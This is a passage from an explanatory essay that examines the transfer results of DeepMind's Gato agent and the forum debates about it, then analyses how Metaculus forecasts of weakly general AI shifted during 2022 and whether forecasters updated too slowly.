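To test Gato on new tasks, Reed and colleagues removed all the data for four control tasks before training. They wanted Gato to learn each task from a demonstration in its prompt, as GPT-3 does with text. But a single image can take more than a hundred tokens, so Gato's 1,024-token context window sometimes holds only a few moments of play. In early trials on new environments, prompting with a demonstration did not significantly improve performance over using no prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Gato instead, which meant that a person had to supply recordings of each new task.

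They compared four starting points for the fine-tuning: a network trained on all the remaining data, one trained only on the same domain as the new task, one trained only on text and images, and one with no earlier training. Each comparison required training new networks, so they saved computation by using the 364-million-parameter size. The results came out differently from task to task:

| Held-out task | Which starting point worked best | Effect of text and images alone |
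|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging a pole upright on a moving cart) | All data, followed by same-domain data | No benefit |
| Assembly (a simulated arm fits a part onto a peg) | All data, narrowly ahead of same-domain data | Worse than no earlier training |
| Gathering apples in DM Lab | All data and same-domain data about equal | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | No earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

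The paper's best evidence for transfer between domains comes from cartpole and assembly, two tasks in which the network receives numbers such as positions and speeds, with no images. Training on text and images alone did not help with either task, so the advantage of the full mixture over same-domain data probably came from control tasks in other domains. The advantage was modest, especially on assembly, but consistent across the different amounts of fine-tuning data.

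The DM Lab result is less informative than it looks because training on other DM Lab tasks already brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, leaving almost no room for other data to help. A harder task might have shown a benefit or harm. The gain from text and images is more interesting. The researchers suggested that practice in captioning photographs could carry over because DM Lab scenes look fairly natural.

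On the Atari game Boxing, the network without pretraining seemed to do better than the others. Reed and colleagues guessed that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. That would explain why pretraining on photographs didn't help, but it is a little surprising that pretraining on other Atari games didn't help either.

In *Gato's Generalisation*, a May 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Oliver Sourbut drew a more sceptical lesson from the same experiments, though he said he was playing devil's advocate. In his reading, fine-tuning is fast when the earlier training included closely related tasks, slow when it did not, and made worse by unrelated distractions. This roughly fits most of the results, but not the two tasks on which the full mixture beat same-domain data, or boxing, where even the related games failed to help.

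Sourbut also objected that a claim about general ability needed more than four held-out tasks, and perhaps more than one held-out Atari game. He was right, because the training data still contained other tasks from the same domains (DM Control, Meta-World, DM Lab and Atari). Andreas had asked about tasks unlike those in training, and none of the four is that different. Sourbut said that success on a task from outside the training domains would substantially change his mind. He also proposed a less demanding experiment: train a network without any image data and see whether the DM Lab benefit disappeared. He suspected that nearly all of the benefit came from learning to process images, which is useful but isn't general skill at acting.

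The researchers tested each network every hundred steps of fine-tuning, smoothed the scores and reported the highest value. This makes every network look somewhat better than it would if they had chosen the stopping point in advance. They used the same method for all four starting points, so it probably affects the absolute scores more than their order.

### Stacking blue on green

The robot experiments showed a much larger effect. In the first, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on recordings of the arm stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes. Ten episodes were enough for Gato to match the agent that had made the recordings. Gato did best with 100 or 1,000 episodes, surpassing that agent, and slightly worse with 5,000.

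"A Generalist Agent" also reports this experiment in simulation with all three sizes of network. The larger networks generally needed fewer episodes to adapt, and the smallest was clearly the worst. The middle one got worse after fine-tuning on a single episode, apparently because it overfitted. This is the paper's most direct evidence that size helps a network adapt, though it comes from one family of tasks, which Gato already knew well except for the shapes.

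The second experiment gave Gato a new goal, stacking a blue block on a green one. In all of its earlier robot data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations, totaling 2 hours and 45 minutes, by guiding the real arm with a 3D mouse (a controller that moves in every direction). They then fine-tuned Gato on these demonstrations and some simulated examples. Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network that learned the task from scratch succeeded in 0.5%, or one of 200. That network usually moved toward the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but it almost never left a stable stack.

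A roboticist would have found this result valuable, since under three hours of demonstrations had produced a usable, if unreliable, skill. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Gato had already trained on a lot of stacking by the same kind of arm, in simulation and in reality, while the model it was compared with had to learn how to grip a block from the 500 demonstrations alone. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that practice from any benefit of training on Atari, captions or conversation. A network trained only on robot stacking and then fine-tuned on the same demonstrations would have separated them, but the researchers report no such network for this task.

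### Gato against a network that only played Atari

Reed and colleagues also trained a network with Gato's design and all 1.18 billion parameters on only the 51 main Atari games. It beat the average human score on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The agents that supplied the training recordings had played below the human average on the other seven games, so the Atari network beat that average on every game where those agents had reached it.

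So combining Atari with everything else held Gato to 23 games, rather than imitation learning or a network of this size. Gato may have had too few parameters for all its tasks, it may have spent too little of its training on Atari, or some tasks may have interfered with others. The paper took the result as a sign that "scaling Gato may result in even better performance". Sourbut listed this passage among his examples of motivated reasoning.

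His suspicion is understandable, because a generalist had just lost 21 games to a network of its own size and the paper presented this as encouraging. But the inference isn't absurd, since a larger Gato would recover the lost games if the original was short of parameters. Testing this would require training a larger network on the same mixture, separately training Gato for longer, and counting the games again. The paper contains neither experiment. Even full recovery would only bring the generalist level with the Atari network, and positive transfer would mean outperforming it.

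A small network with 79 million parameters, trained on Meta-World alone, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, averaged over 50 tasks. This result can't be compared directly with Gato's Meta-World scores, because the two networks received different information and the researchers scored them differently. Still, it suggests that many of Gato's individual skills needed far fewer than a billion parameters.

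### "Sub-human-level AGI"

In a LessWrong thread on *A Generalist Agent*, a reader pointed to the 450 tasks on which Gato passed 50% of the expert score and asked whether it was fair to call Gato AGI, though not yet superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI." Others preferred "proto-AGI". One participant thought the label could fit if a system counted as learning a new domain whenever someone added data from that domain to its training. The participant admitted that this was cheating, because the system would not be learning by itself, but said that it hardly mattered to someone who only wanted the job done.

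Gato's performance on the 450 tasks can't settle whether it counts as AGI, because it had trained on all of them. If AGI means the ability to do most or all of what people can do intellectually, a system that plays games it learned from recordings and writes poor captions is far from it, and Kokotajlo's phrase depends mostly on the qualifier "sub-human". A forum member who agreed with him cited better evidence, that Gato adapted to new tasks after ten episodes of fine-tuning. But that figure comes from stacking new shapes with a robot arm Gato had already trained on, and earlier training brought no benefit on boxing.

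### The cloud drive

The most detailed criticism came from a machine-learning practitioner who found the paper underwhelming. The practitioner granted that Gato had packed a large number of specialist agents into one network, which researchers call distillation, but thought it was no more of a generalist than a cloud drive holding all the original agents, with a short script to choose which one to run. The practitioner also described the paper's transfer results as mostly or wholly negative.

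This objection repeated Greene's comparison to a games console but added an experiment. Anyone who could train Gato could instead take the existing agent closest to the new task and use all the computation to fine-tune it. The practitioner expected this to work at least for the robot, because earlier research had used the same stacking task, fine-tuning and real arms with broadly similar results. If Gato only matched existing methods while adding a step, engineers would have no reason to use it.

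DeepMind did not report that comparison for the four held-out tasks. The closest one it reported was between training on the full mixture and training only on data from the same domain. The full mixture did better on cartpole and assembly and tied on the apple task, while no kind of earlier training helped on boxing. "Mostly or wholly negative" is therefore too harsh for these four tasks. The practitioner has stronger support from the Atari comparison and from a robot experiment in the paper's appendix, in which, by the practitioner's reading, networks did better without the unrelated data.

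Separate networks for each of Gato's control tasks might not have taken up more space than Gato itself. Sourbut compared Gato with DQN, a series of DeepMind networks from the early 2010s that learned Atari games by trial and error. The later version had little more than a million parameters per game and used a quarter as much experience per game as the agents Gato learned from. At that size, networks for all 596 control tasks would have between 600 million and a billion parameters in total, roughly as many as Gato. This is only a rough guide, since the agents Gato learned from played better than DQN and may have been larger. Sourbut asked for the real figures, because Gato would be an interesting method of distillation if it were much smaller than those agents or needed much less computation to run.

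He also guessed at how Gato might resemble a drive internally. Images, text and joint positions enter the network in recognisably different forms, so the early layers could identify the task from the form of its input and send it along a largely separate route. The tasks would then share parameters without sharing much knowledge. In the Gato paper, Reed and colleagues averaged the activity in the network's middle layer for 11 tasks and found that each task formed its own cluster, with tasks from the same domain close together. This is compatible with his guess, but a network that reused knowledge between related tasks would also place them close together.

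#### Where the recordings come from

Defenders of Gato replied that the drive does not always exist. The recordings can come from a person, a search program too slow to run in practice, or an agent that its owner has deleted or won't share. An agent in a simulator can also rely on information that a real robot would never have, and a network like Gato can learn to imitate the agent's behaviour without that information.

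Some of Gato's training data came from sources other than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The text and photographs came from people. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the demonstrations came from a program that used extra information to find the best solution. On the blue-on-green task, the researchers had no agent to copy, so they guided the arm themselves. The practitioner replied that agents trained by reinforcement learning still supplied most of the control data, which is true, and that the control results were the ones people were excited about. The cloud drive comparison accurately describes most of Gato's training, but it is wrong about what the method requires.

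#### Whether transfer would come with size

Another reply was that nobody should have expected much transfer from such a small network trained on so few tasks, and that transfer would appear as the network and the number of tasks grew. The defender who made this argument was not surprised by Gato and thought that people alarmed by it should have been alarmed already. The defender argued that a unified network mattered because separate agents stored on the same drive can never gain from transfer, however many there are.

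The practitioner did not dispute that Gato would improve with size, as nearly every worthwhile method did by 2022. The open question was whether it would ever become the best available method for any task. Engineers already benefited from transfer by training on one related task or a group of similar ones. Gato went to the extreme of including everything, and the practitioner suspected that a middle course would work best, since a fixed budget could be spent on relevant data instead.

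Neither side could prove its case from the paper. The larger networks adapted faster on the robot task, as the defender would have predicted, but the held-out tests used only one network size, so they can't show how transfer between domains changes with scale. Those tests don't clearly favour a middle course either, since the full mixture did best on two of the four tasks.

One reader took the results as slight evidence against a single general AI and in favour of a future with many specialised services. A supporter of scaling answered that the early GPT models had rarely beaten specialised systems either, and that the companies planning general agents intended to train networks a hundred times larger on far more varied data. GPT was a good precedent, but language researchers had measured the scaling trend across many model sizes before relying on it, and Gato's results covered only three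 sizes.

### Whether Gato could plan

One participant in the thread on *A Generalist Agent* objected to calling Gato AGI, arguing that it could not plan. Somebody answered that stacking blocks and playing Atari must take some planning. The sceptic replied that Gato had trained on exactly those tasks and "just" did mimicry, whereas planning meant simulating what would happen under different actions and using the result to do something new.

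A defender asked why a network that predicts tokens should be unable to plan, and in what sense Gato hadn't already learned to plan by predicting one step ahead so many times. This would be a strong reply if Gato had learned to predict what it would see next, but it was trained to predict only text and actions, not their consequences. It might still have acquired some internal picture of what its actions do, because that would help it choose the same actions as a good player. But the training didn't require one, and the paper doesn't test for it.

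Gato's tasks could not easily have shown whether it was planning or imitating. One was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and some mistakes can't be undone, so a good player has to think ahead. Gato learned it from a capable agent's recorded games, so it could have played well either by planning or by learning which moves such an agent tends to make in similar positions.

The same defender argued that a network can still learn after its parameters are fixed, as GPT-3 does from examples in its prompt, and thought that some of Gato's training tasks should have encouraged this. The sceptic replied that Gato would forget quickly because its context window was so short. The paper's results support the sceptic, at least for the network DeepMind had built, because prompting gave no significant improvement in the early trials on new environments. The defender had also mentioned adding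 a longer memory, and the trials did not rule out that this could help.

The sceptic expected Gato to improve steadily as it grew, until methods with planning built in overtook it. The sceptic's preferred example of such a method was Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. A much larger Gato might even become generally intelligent, in the sceptic's view, but only with many more demonstrations, which would then contain most of the intelligence. This position is more careful than "mimicry" suggests, because the sceptic accepted that scaling would keep working and disputed only whether it would be the most efficient way forward.

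### What PaLM's budget would have bought

A commenter in the thread on *A Generalist Agent* also estimated that DeepMind could have made Gato 106 times larger with PaLM's budget. Training Gato had taken 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips about four days, or roughly $49,000 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour. PaLM had used 8,404,992 chip-hours on the newer TPUv4 chips, at an estimated cost of more than $11 million.

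The estimate can be checked with a standard approximation for the computation used in training:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Gato trained for a million steps on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so

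$$D = 10^6 \times 512 \times 1{,}024 \approx 524 \text{ billion}$$

$$C_{\text{Gato}} \approx 6 \times (1.18 \times 10^9) \times (5.24 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{21}$$

PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on about 780 billion tokens, which gives $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 680 times as many as Gato. Chip-hours give a similar ratio, since PaLM used about 340 times as many as Gato, and its TPUv4 chips can do a little more than twice the work of Gato's TPUv3s.

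How large a network that budget should train depends on how many tokens each parameter gets. Chinchilla's balance was 20 tokens per parameter (1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters). Setting $D = 20N$ gives

$$C \approx 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{\frac{2.5 \times 10^{24}}{120}} \approx 145 \text{ billion}$$

This is about 123 times Gato's size. The forum's estimate of 106 times, or about 125 billion parameters, was sound but slightly low.

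The multiple is so large partly because Gato was unusually small for the computation spent on it. It trained on about 440 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. At Chinchilla's ratio, DeepMind could have spent Gato's budget on a network of about 5.6 billion parameters, nearly five times as large, if the network had not needed to control a robot in real time. If PaLM's budget had been spent at Gato's ratio, it would have produced a network of about 31 billion parameters, only about 26 times larger than Gato.

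However, Chinchilla's rule came from experiments on text, and nobody had shown that it held for a mixture of joint movements, game screens and captions. Gato was trained mostly on control data, where many of the tokens are observations it never had to predict. Three networks, compared after the same number of tokens, were not enough to work out a separate rule for Gato.

Data was probably a bigger obstacle to scaling up Gato than money. A network of 145 billion parameters would need about 2.9 trillion training tokens, and with Gato's mixture some 2.5 trillion of them would be control data. Text already exists in enormous quantities, but somebody has to produce recordings of skilled behaviour, by training an agent or guiding a robot arm by hand. For this reason, one LessWrong commenter was 95% confident that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger with 100 times as much data. The same commenter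 expected that a version 1,000 times larger, if anyone could make one, would be very capable, and gave it an even chance of quickly learning almost any problem of the scale it had trained on.

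## How AGI dates on Metaculus moved in 2022

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and are scored on accuracy. Early in 2022 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" around 2042, but by the end of October they expected it in 2028. Gato can explain only part of this change, because the forecast had already moved to 2033 by mid-April, more than three weeks before DeepMind announced Gato.

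### How Metaculus arrives at a date

People who answer a "when" question on Metaculus enter a probability distribution over dates, built from up to five bell-shaped curves with different weights. Metaculus combines these distributions, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the result as the Community Prediction. Journalists and bloggers usually quote its median. A median of 2033 means that forecasters, taken together, thought the event was as likely to come after 2033 as before it, and perhaps long after.

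Because of the weighting, a small group can move the figure. On a question with $N$ forecasters, roughly $\sqrt{N}$ of them have to update their predictions to change the result substantially, or about 17 people out of 300. When news breaks, a few enthusiasts can shift the date before most of the other forecasters respond.

When forecasters are very unsure, a modest change of opinion can also move the median by several years. Suppose, hypothetically, that the community gives a 2% chance to each year around the median. If it then moves 10 percentage points of probability from the distant future to the next few years, the median comes forward by five years.

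### What the question asks

On 18 January 2020 a user named Anthony opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). He was probably Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus. The question once had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and under that title it set four conditions. A single unified software system must be able to do all of the following:

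- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversational programs.
- Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. The items turn on ambiguous pronouns. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020 (a score of 600 in 2016). It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
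- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A "unified" system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress in words and identify objects while it plays a video game. Anthony added that he wanted this requirement to exclude a set of specialised programs "cobbled together" to pass the four tests, and that it was not really an extra test of introspection.

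The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the conditions. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day a talk, paper or press release first describes the system and its abilities to the public.

Anthony chose tests that a typical college-educated person could complete easily, and he described the standard as somewhat lower than that of another Metaculus question on human-machine parity. A system could pass the tests and still fall far short of doing most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do, which readers of the headline date did not always notice. The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) took its title from the median for "weakly general AI", although it quoted Scott Alexander's warning that the term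 doesn't necessarily mean full equivalence to a human.

DeepMind did not claim that Gato met any of the four conditions. De Freitas had said Gato was still far from passing a real Turing test, and the Gato paper reported no scores on Winograd schemas or the SAT. Gato had learned its Atari games by imitation, whereas the fourth condition requires learning a game quickly by playing it.

### The medians from 2020 to October 2022

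Metaculus also has a stricter AGI question, with harder tests and a later median. Writing from 2022 and soon afterwards provides a partial record of the forecasts on both questions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* looked back at the weaker question, and Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gave both medians for 31 October 2022. Several more figures appear in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a LessWrong post of 20 May 2022. The commenters include a reader called artifex, Rob Bensinger, David Johnston (who forecast on the weaker question) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong).

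| When | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI question | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder, looking back |
| Early 2022 (approximate) | 2042 | 2052 | The Decoder and Johnston; Bensinger for the stricter question |
| 19 April 2022 | 2033 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| May 2022, after Gato | About 2028 | 2035 | Worked out from Yudkowsky's account; Bensinger for the stricter question |
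| July 2022 | – | June 2036 | artifex |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | artifex |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |

The entries for 19 April and 31 October are the most reliable because they give a median for a known day. Bensinger and artifex did not say exactly which question they meant, but it was almost certainly the stricter one, because their dates agree well with each other and are too late to come from the weaker question after Gato.

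The median for the weaker question seems to have fallen to 2028 or 2029 in May, though the figure has to be inferred. Yudkowsky wrote on 18 April that the median had come forward by about five years, and on 12 May that it had come forward by "that much again". Five years before 2033 is 2028, and the blogger who had written about 2033 later added "Update: 2029!!" to the title. DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May, so either the median fell within hours, before many forecasters could have read the paper closely, or part of this second fall also came before Gato.

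The stricter question was less stable. Its median date rose by seven years between July and September. No well-known setback in AI explains that rise, so a fall of five years may not mean much either.

### Why Gato in particular could move the date

Johnston's comment is the best account of how Gato changed a forecaster's thinking at the time. His main doubt had been whether anyone would try to do "wordy things + game playing" on a single system. If researchers never found that combination exciting, separate systems might pass all the tests years before one system did, and the question would stay open until then. Gato did both kinds of task, so he saw little reason to expect that delay anymore. His forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 in response to Gato.

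His reasoning splits the forecast into two parts:

$$P(\text{question resolves by a date}) = P(\text{abilities exist}) \times P(\text{someone combines them, if they exist})$$

Invented numbers show how much the second part can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance that AI will have all the necessary abilities by 2030, and a 0.4 chance that, if so, someone will have put them into one system. The forecast is

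$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$$

Gato then persuades the forecaster that laboratories do want to build such systems, and the second number rises to 0.9:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$$

The forecast has more than doubled, though the forecaster has learned nothing about how capable AI will be in 2030. This explains how Gato could matter to the Metaculus question even though its conversation and captions were poor.

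Johnston's argument is sound, but it applies only to a question that requires one system to do several unrelated things. It gives no reason, for instance, to expect an earlier date for AI that can do most human jobs. It may not justify a number as high as 0.9 for this question either. The "unified" clause describes abilities such as discussing a game while playing it, which DeepMind had not shown Gato doing. Someone also had to choose to teach the same system Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. And a company that trains on web text might struggle to show that the text contained fewer than ten SAT exams.

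The forecast date on the stricter question also moved earlier, by 17 years on Bensinger's figures. Its tests are harder, so the obstacle is more likely to be developing the abilities than finding someone willing to combine them. Some forecasters must therefore have changed their minds about how fast AI was improving, and by May 2022 they had many reasons besides Gato to do so.

### Other reasons for the change

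The other AI results of that spring are the obvious alternative explanation. Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 had all appeared by 19 April, when the forecast on the weaker question had already fallen nine years, from 2042 to 2033. Gato came out after that date, so it cannot have caused this fall, which was larger than the later one. Zack M. Davis, another commenter on Jotto999's post, listed DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato together as the results that had finally convinced Metaculus forecasters that deep learning worked.

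The change may have begun even earlier. In a later LessWrong thread, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, readers discussed a plot of forecasts on the stricter question. One reader saw an upside-down V, with the predicted date moving later throughout 2021 and then falling steeply from about December. This reader thought Chinchilla, Gato and other developments could have explained a turn in February 2022 or later, but remembered nothing pivotal in December.

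Another reader replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021. The reader also suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, which has a language model write out intermediate steps before answering, had started to attract attention around then. Whether the turn came in December or March, it came before Gato's release in May, so the exact month matters little here.

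Forecasters also copy each other. Johnston wrote that he tended to "defer somewhat to the community". Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens to limit the influence of the earliest forecasts on later ones, but this question had been open for more than two years. Copying can make agreement look stronger than it is. If 17 out of 300 people respond to Gato and the rest then follow the median down, the new date appears to reflect the judgment of all 300 but rests on that of 17. Deferring usually improves a person's own forecasts, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards how many people found Gato persuasive.

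Nobody can divide the fourteen-year drop neatly among these causes. Gato probably accounts for most of the drop from 2033 to about 2028, with some contribution from copying, given the close timing and what Johnston said about his own forecast. Gato does not account for the larger drop before that.

### A tournament with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Hadshar reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, so they did most or all of their work after Gato's release.

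The tournament's forecasters estimated when a unified system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The judges in an adversarial Turing test ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. Hadshar ranks the difficulty of these criteria between those of the two Metaculus questions. If the tournament's forecasters had agreed with the Metaculus community, their median would have fallen between 2028 and 2040.

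The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts, who included specialists in nuclear and biological risks as well as AI, had a median of 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. The median among nine AI experts was also 2046. The superforecasters' date was at least twenty years later than Metaculus would suggest, although both groups had access to the same news.

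The difference may come partly from who takes part. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who choose one about AGI are probably more excited about AI than most. The tournament recruited people to forecast many kinds of catastrophe, organised them into teams and gave prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2060 could not be checked in time to reward anyone, so it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. This encourages careful thought, but it might also discourage forecasters from departing from the expected answer.

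Some teams cited other forecasts that had "moved forward lately" as a reason to expect AI sooner. Others objected that arguments from recent progress relied too much on the last few years. The discussions reduced the spread of the superforecasters' median dates by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

Hadshar avoided calling the tournament's dates better. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and there is little evidence of how well they forecast technical questions decades ahead. Their answers were also hard to reconcile. In a survey after the tournament, about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it an even chance or better by 2070, just two years earlier. For the second question, the survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy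 as profoundly, so some of them may have used a less demanding definition for the first.

The tournament shows that an informed person could reasonably know about Gato and still not expect AI within a few years. People with a strong incentive and months to think about it still reached dates decades apart.

### Whether forecasters should have seen it coming

Yudkowsky thought the 2022 forecasts showed bad reasoning however they turned out. On 18 April he complained about watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier. He wondered whether Metaculus forecasters would do better if they predicted what their forecast would be in three years. On 12 May he wrote that other people needed "an obvious whack on the head" to reach conclusions they could have worked out for themselves, and that he "didn't update off this".

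Daniel Kokotajlo, who had called Gato sub-human-level AGI, found Yudkowsky rude but agreed with him on this point. Kokotajlo wrote that Metaculus "really should have updated earlier" because Gato "just put together components that were already published in the last few years".

#### Pricing in the news

The principle behind the complaint is a simple result in probability. Today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in April 2022 a forecaster is 90% sure that some laboratory will soon combine language and games in one network. She would then put the chance of weakly general AI by 2035 at 0.6, and at 0.2 if nobody had done it. Her forecast in April has to be

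$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

When Gato appears, the forecaster raises her forecast only from 0.56 to 0.60, because she expected the news and had already counted most of it. If Gato had not appeared, she would have lowered her forecast to 0.20.

A forecaster who thought the combination only 30% likely would have started much lower:

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

This forecaster also moves to 0.60 after Gato, a jump of 28 percentage points, and neither forecaster has broken any rule. A large jump shows that the news was surprising, and it is a mistake only if the forecaster should have expected the news.

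This was the real disagreement between Kokotajlo and Johnston. Kokotajlo was considering whether such a system could be built, while Johnston had doubted that anyone would want to build it. Published components are good evidence on the first question but weaker evidence on the second. Even so, Kokotajlo seems to have the stronger argument. DeepMind was best known for programs that played games, and by early 2022 it also had large language models. A forecaster who expected the abilities to exist in the 2030s had to think it quite likely that DeepMind and every other laboratory would leave them in separate systems for years. That was possible, but less likely than Johnston's eight-year move suggests he had thought.

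However, someone could have correctly expected AI to advance quickly without knowing which results would come in April and May. The issue of the *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022) that covered the dispute also described an attempt to predict AI progress on individual tasks, which found that recent improvement on a task gave "exactly zero predictive power" for how much the next model would improve on it.

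#### Whether a steady trend is a sign of error

Yudkowsky's complaint about predictable directions goes further than the rule about averages, and that part is wrong as a general claim. In the first example above, the forecast rises nine times out of ten, but only by 4 points, and falls by 36 points the tenth time. The average change is zero:

$$0.9 \times 0.04 - 0.1 \times 0.36 = 0$$

Anyone could have predicted the direction of her next change and been right 90% of the time, without finding a mistake in her forecast.

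A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the site's forecasts, gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting the chance that a zero will come up at least once. The forecast starts at about 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first day, 57% after the second, and eventually 0% after the tenth. The forecasts fall every day even though each one is correct.

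The rule about averages applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Each day without AGI pushes the median slightly later, which may partly explain why the stricter question drifted later during 2021. A predictable shift to an earlier median can also be reasonable. A forecaster might think AGI will probably come within fifteen years but could take a century. She should expect new evidence to favour the earlier date in most cases, moving her median earlier, and on rare occasions to move it decades later.

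People who extended the trend got strange results. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one participant fitted a straight line to all the forecasts on the stricter question and found that the expected date had come forward by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would meet the present on 9 October 2025, and AGI would arrive that day. When the participant used only the forecasts from 2022 onward, the rate rose to 16 years per year and the AGI date moved to 31 October 2023.

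It is fairer to read Yudkowsky as making a specific claim about AI. Davis thought that Yudkowsky had adjusted his views to account for the success of deep learning in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, and that the forecasters needed six more years of evidence to do the same. If Davis was right, the forecasters did make an error, but the shape of their graph does not prove it. Proving it would require comparing what they believed in 2016 or 2020 with what the evidence supported at the time.

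#### Jotto999's demand for a record

Jotto999, whom the *Forecasting Newsletter* called an experienced Metaculus forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky had no standing to mock people who put their forecasts on record. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, he wrote that a track record requires forecasts that are registered beforehand, clear enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, accompanied by numerical probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck or selection.

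Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming years because he thought the habit harmed people's thinking and mental health, and because he feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". He acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that a forecaster who is very unsure can give a wide distribution.

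Yudkowsky did have a few recorded bets, including one with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They had given it probabilities of 8% and 16%, and Christiano expected the outcome to be mostly noise.

In the comments, Yudkowsky still claimed a success. He said that his question in April about what the forecast would look like in three years had implied that it would fall again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the median had stayed where it was, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten about it.

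The commenter artifex had a better objection. He gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would also move five years later at some point. He later reported that both had happened. Such predictions are easy to get right when the figure is volatile, and artifex did not think he deserved much credit for his.

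Jotto999 was right to insist on scores, because watching the crowd move towards one's own position feels like being proved right when it may not be. Consider, with invented numbers, twenty events that each have an 80% chance of happening. The crowd says 80% for each, and a pundit says 95%. Sixteen of them happen, and on all sixteen the crowd moves towards the pundit as the evidence comes in. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), gives a different verdict. Lower is better:

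$$\text{Crowd: } 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

$$\text{Pundit: } 0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.18$$

The pundit is the worse forecaster despite having been "ahead" of the crowd sixteen times out of twenty. Without a set of scored forecasts, nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky was like this pundit or was better than the community. Bensinger thought the community's move from 2052 to 2035 deserved only a small update in Yudkowsky's favour, which seems about right given so little data.

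But Jotto999's argument does not support the forecasts themselves. Someone with no track record can still be right that other people were slow, and Kokotajlo's point about components would be just as good if an anonymous reader had made it.

### Whether Metaculus updates too slowly

If forecasters take in news gradually, a rise in the forecast today should make another rise tomorrow more likely. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, after Scott Alexander remarked on a wartime forecast that fell almost every day. Alexander suggested that old forecasts might be holding the overall figure back while newcomers slowly moved it towards the right answer.

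Overall, the analysis found instead that a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because a few stray predictions move the figure on questions with few forecasters. Popular questions did show some momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next day's, but the effect disappeared over two days. The analyst had "to torture the data" to find even this much and wasn't fully convinced it was real.

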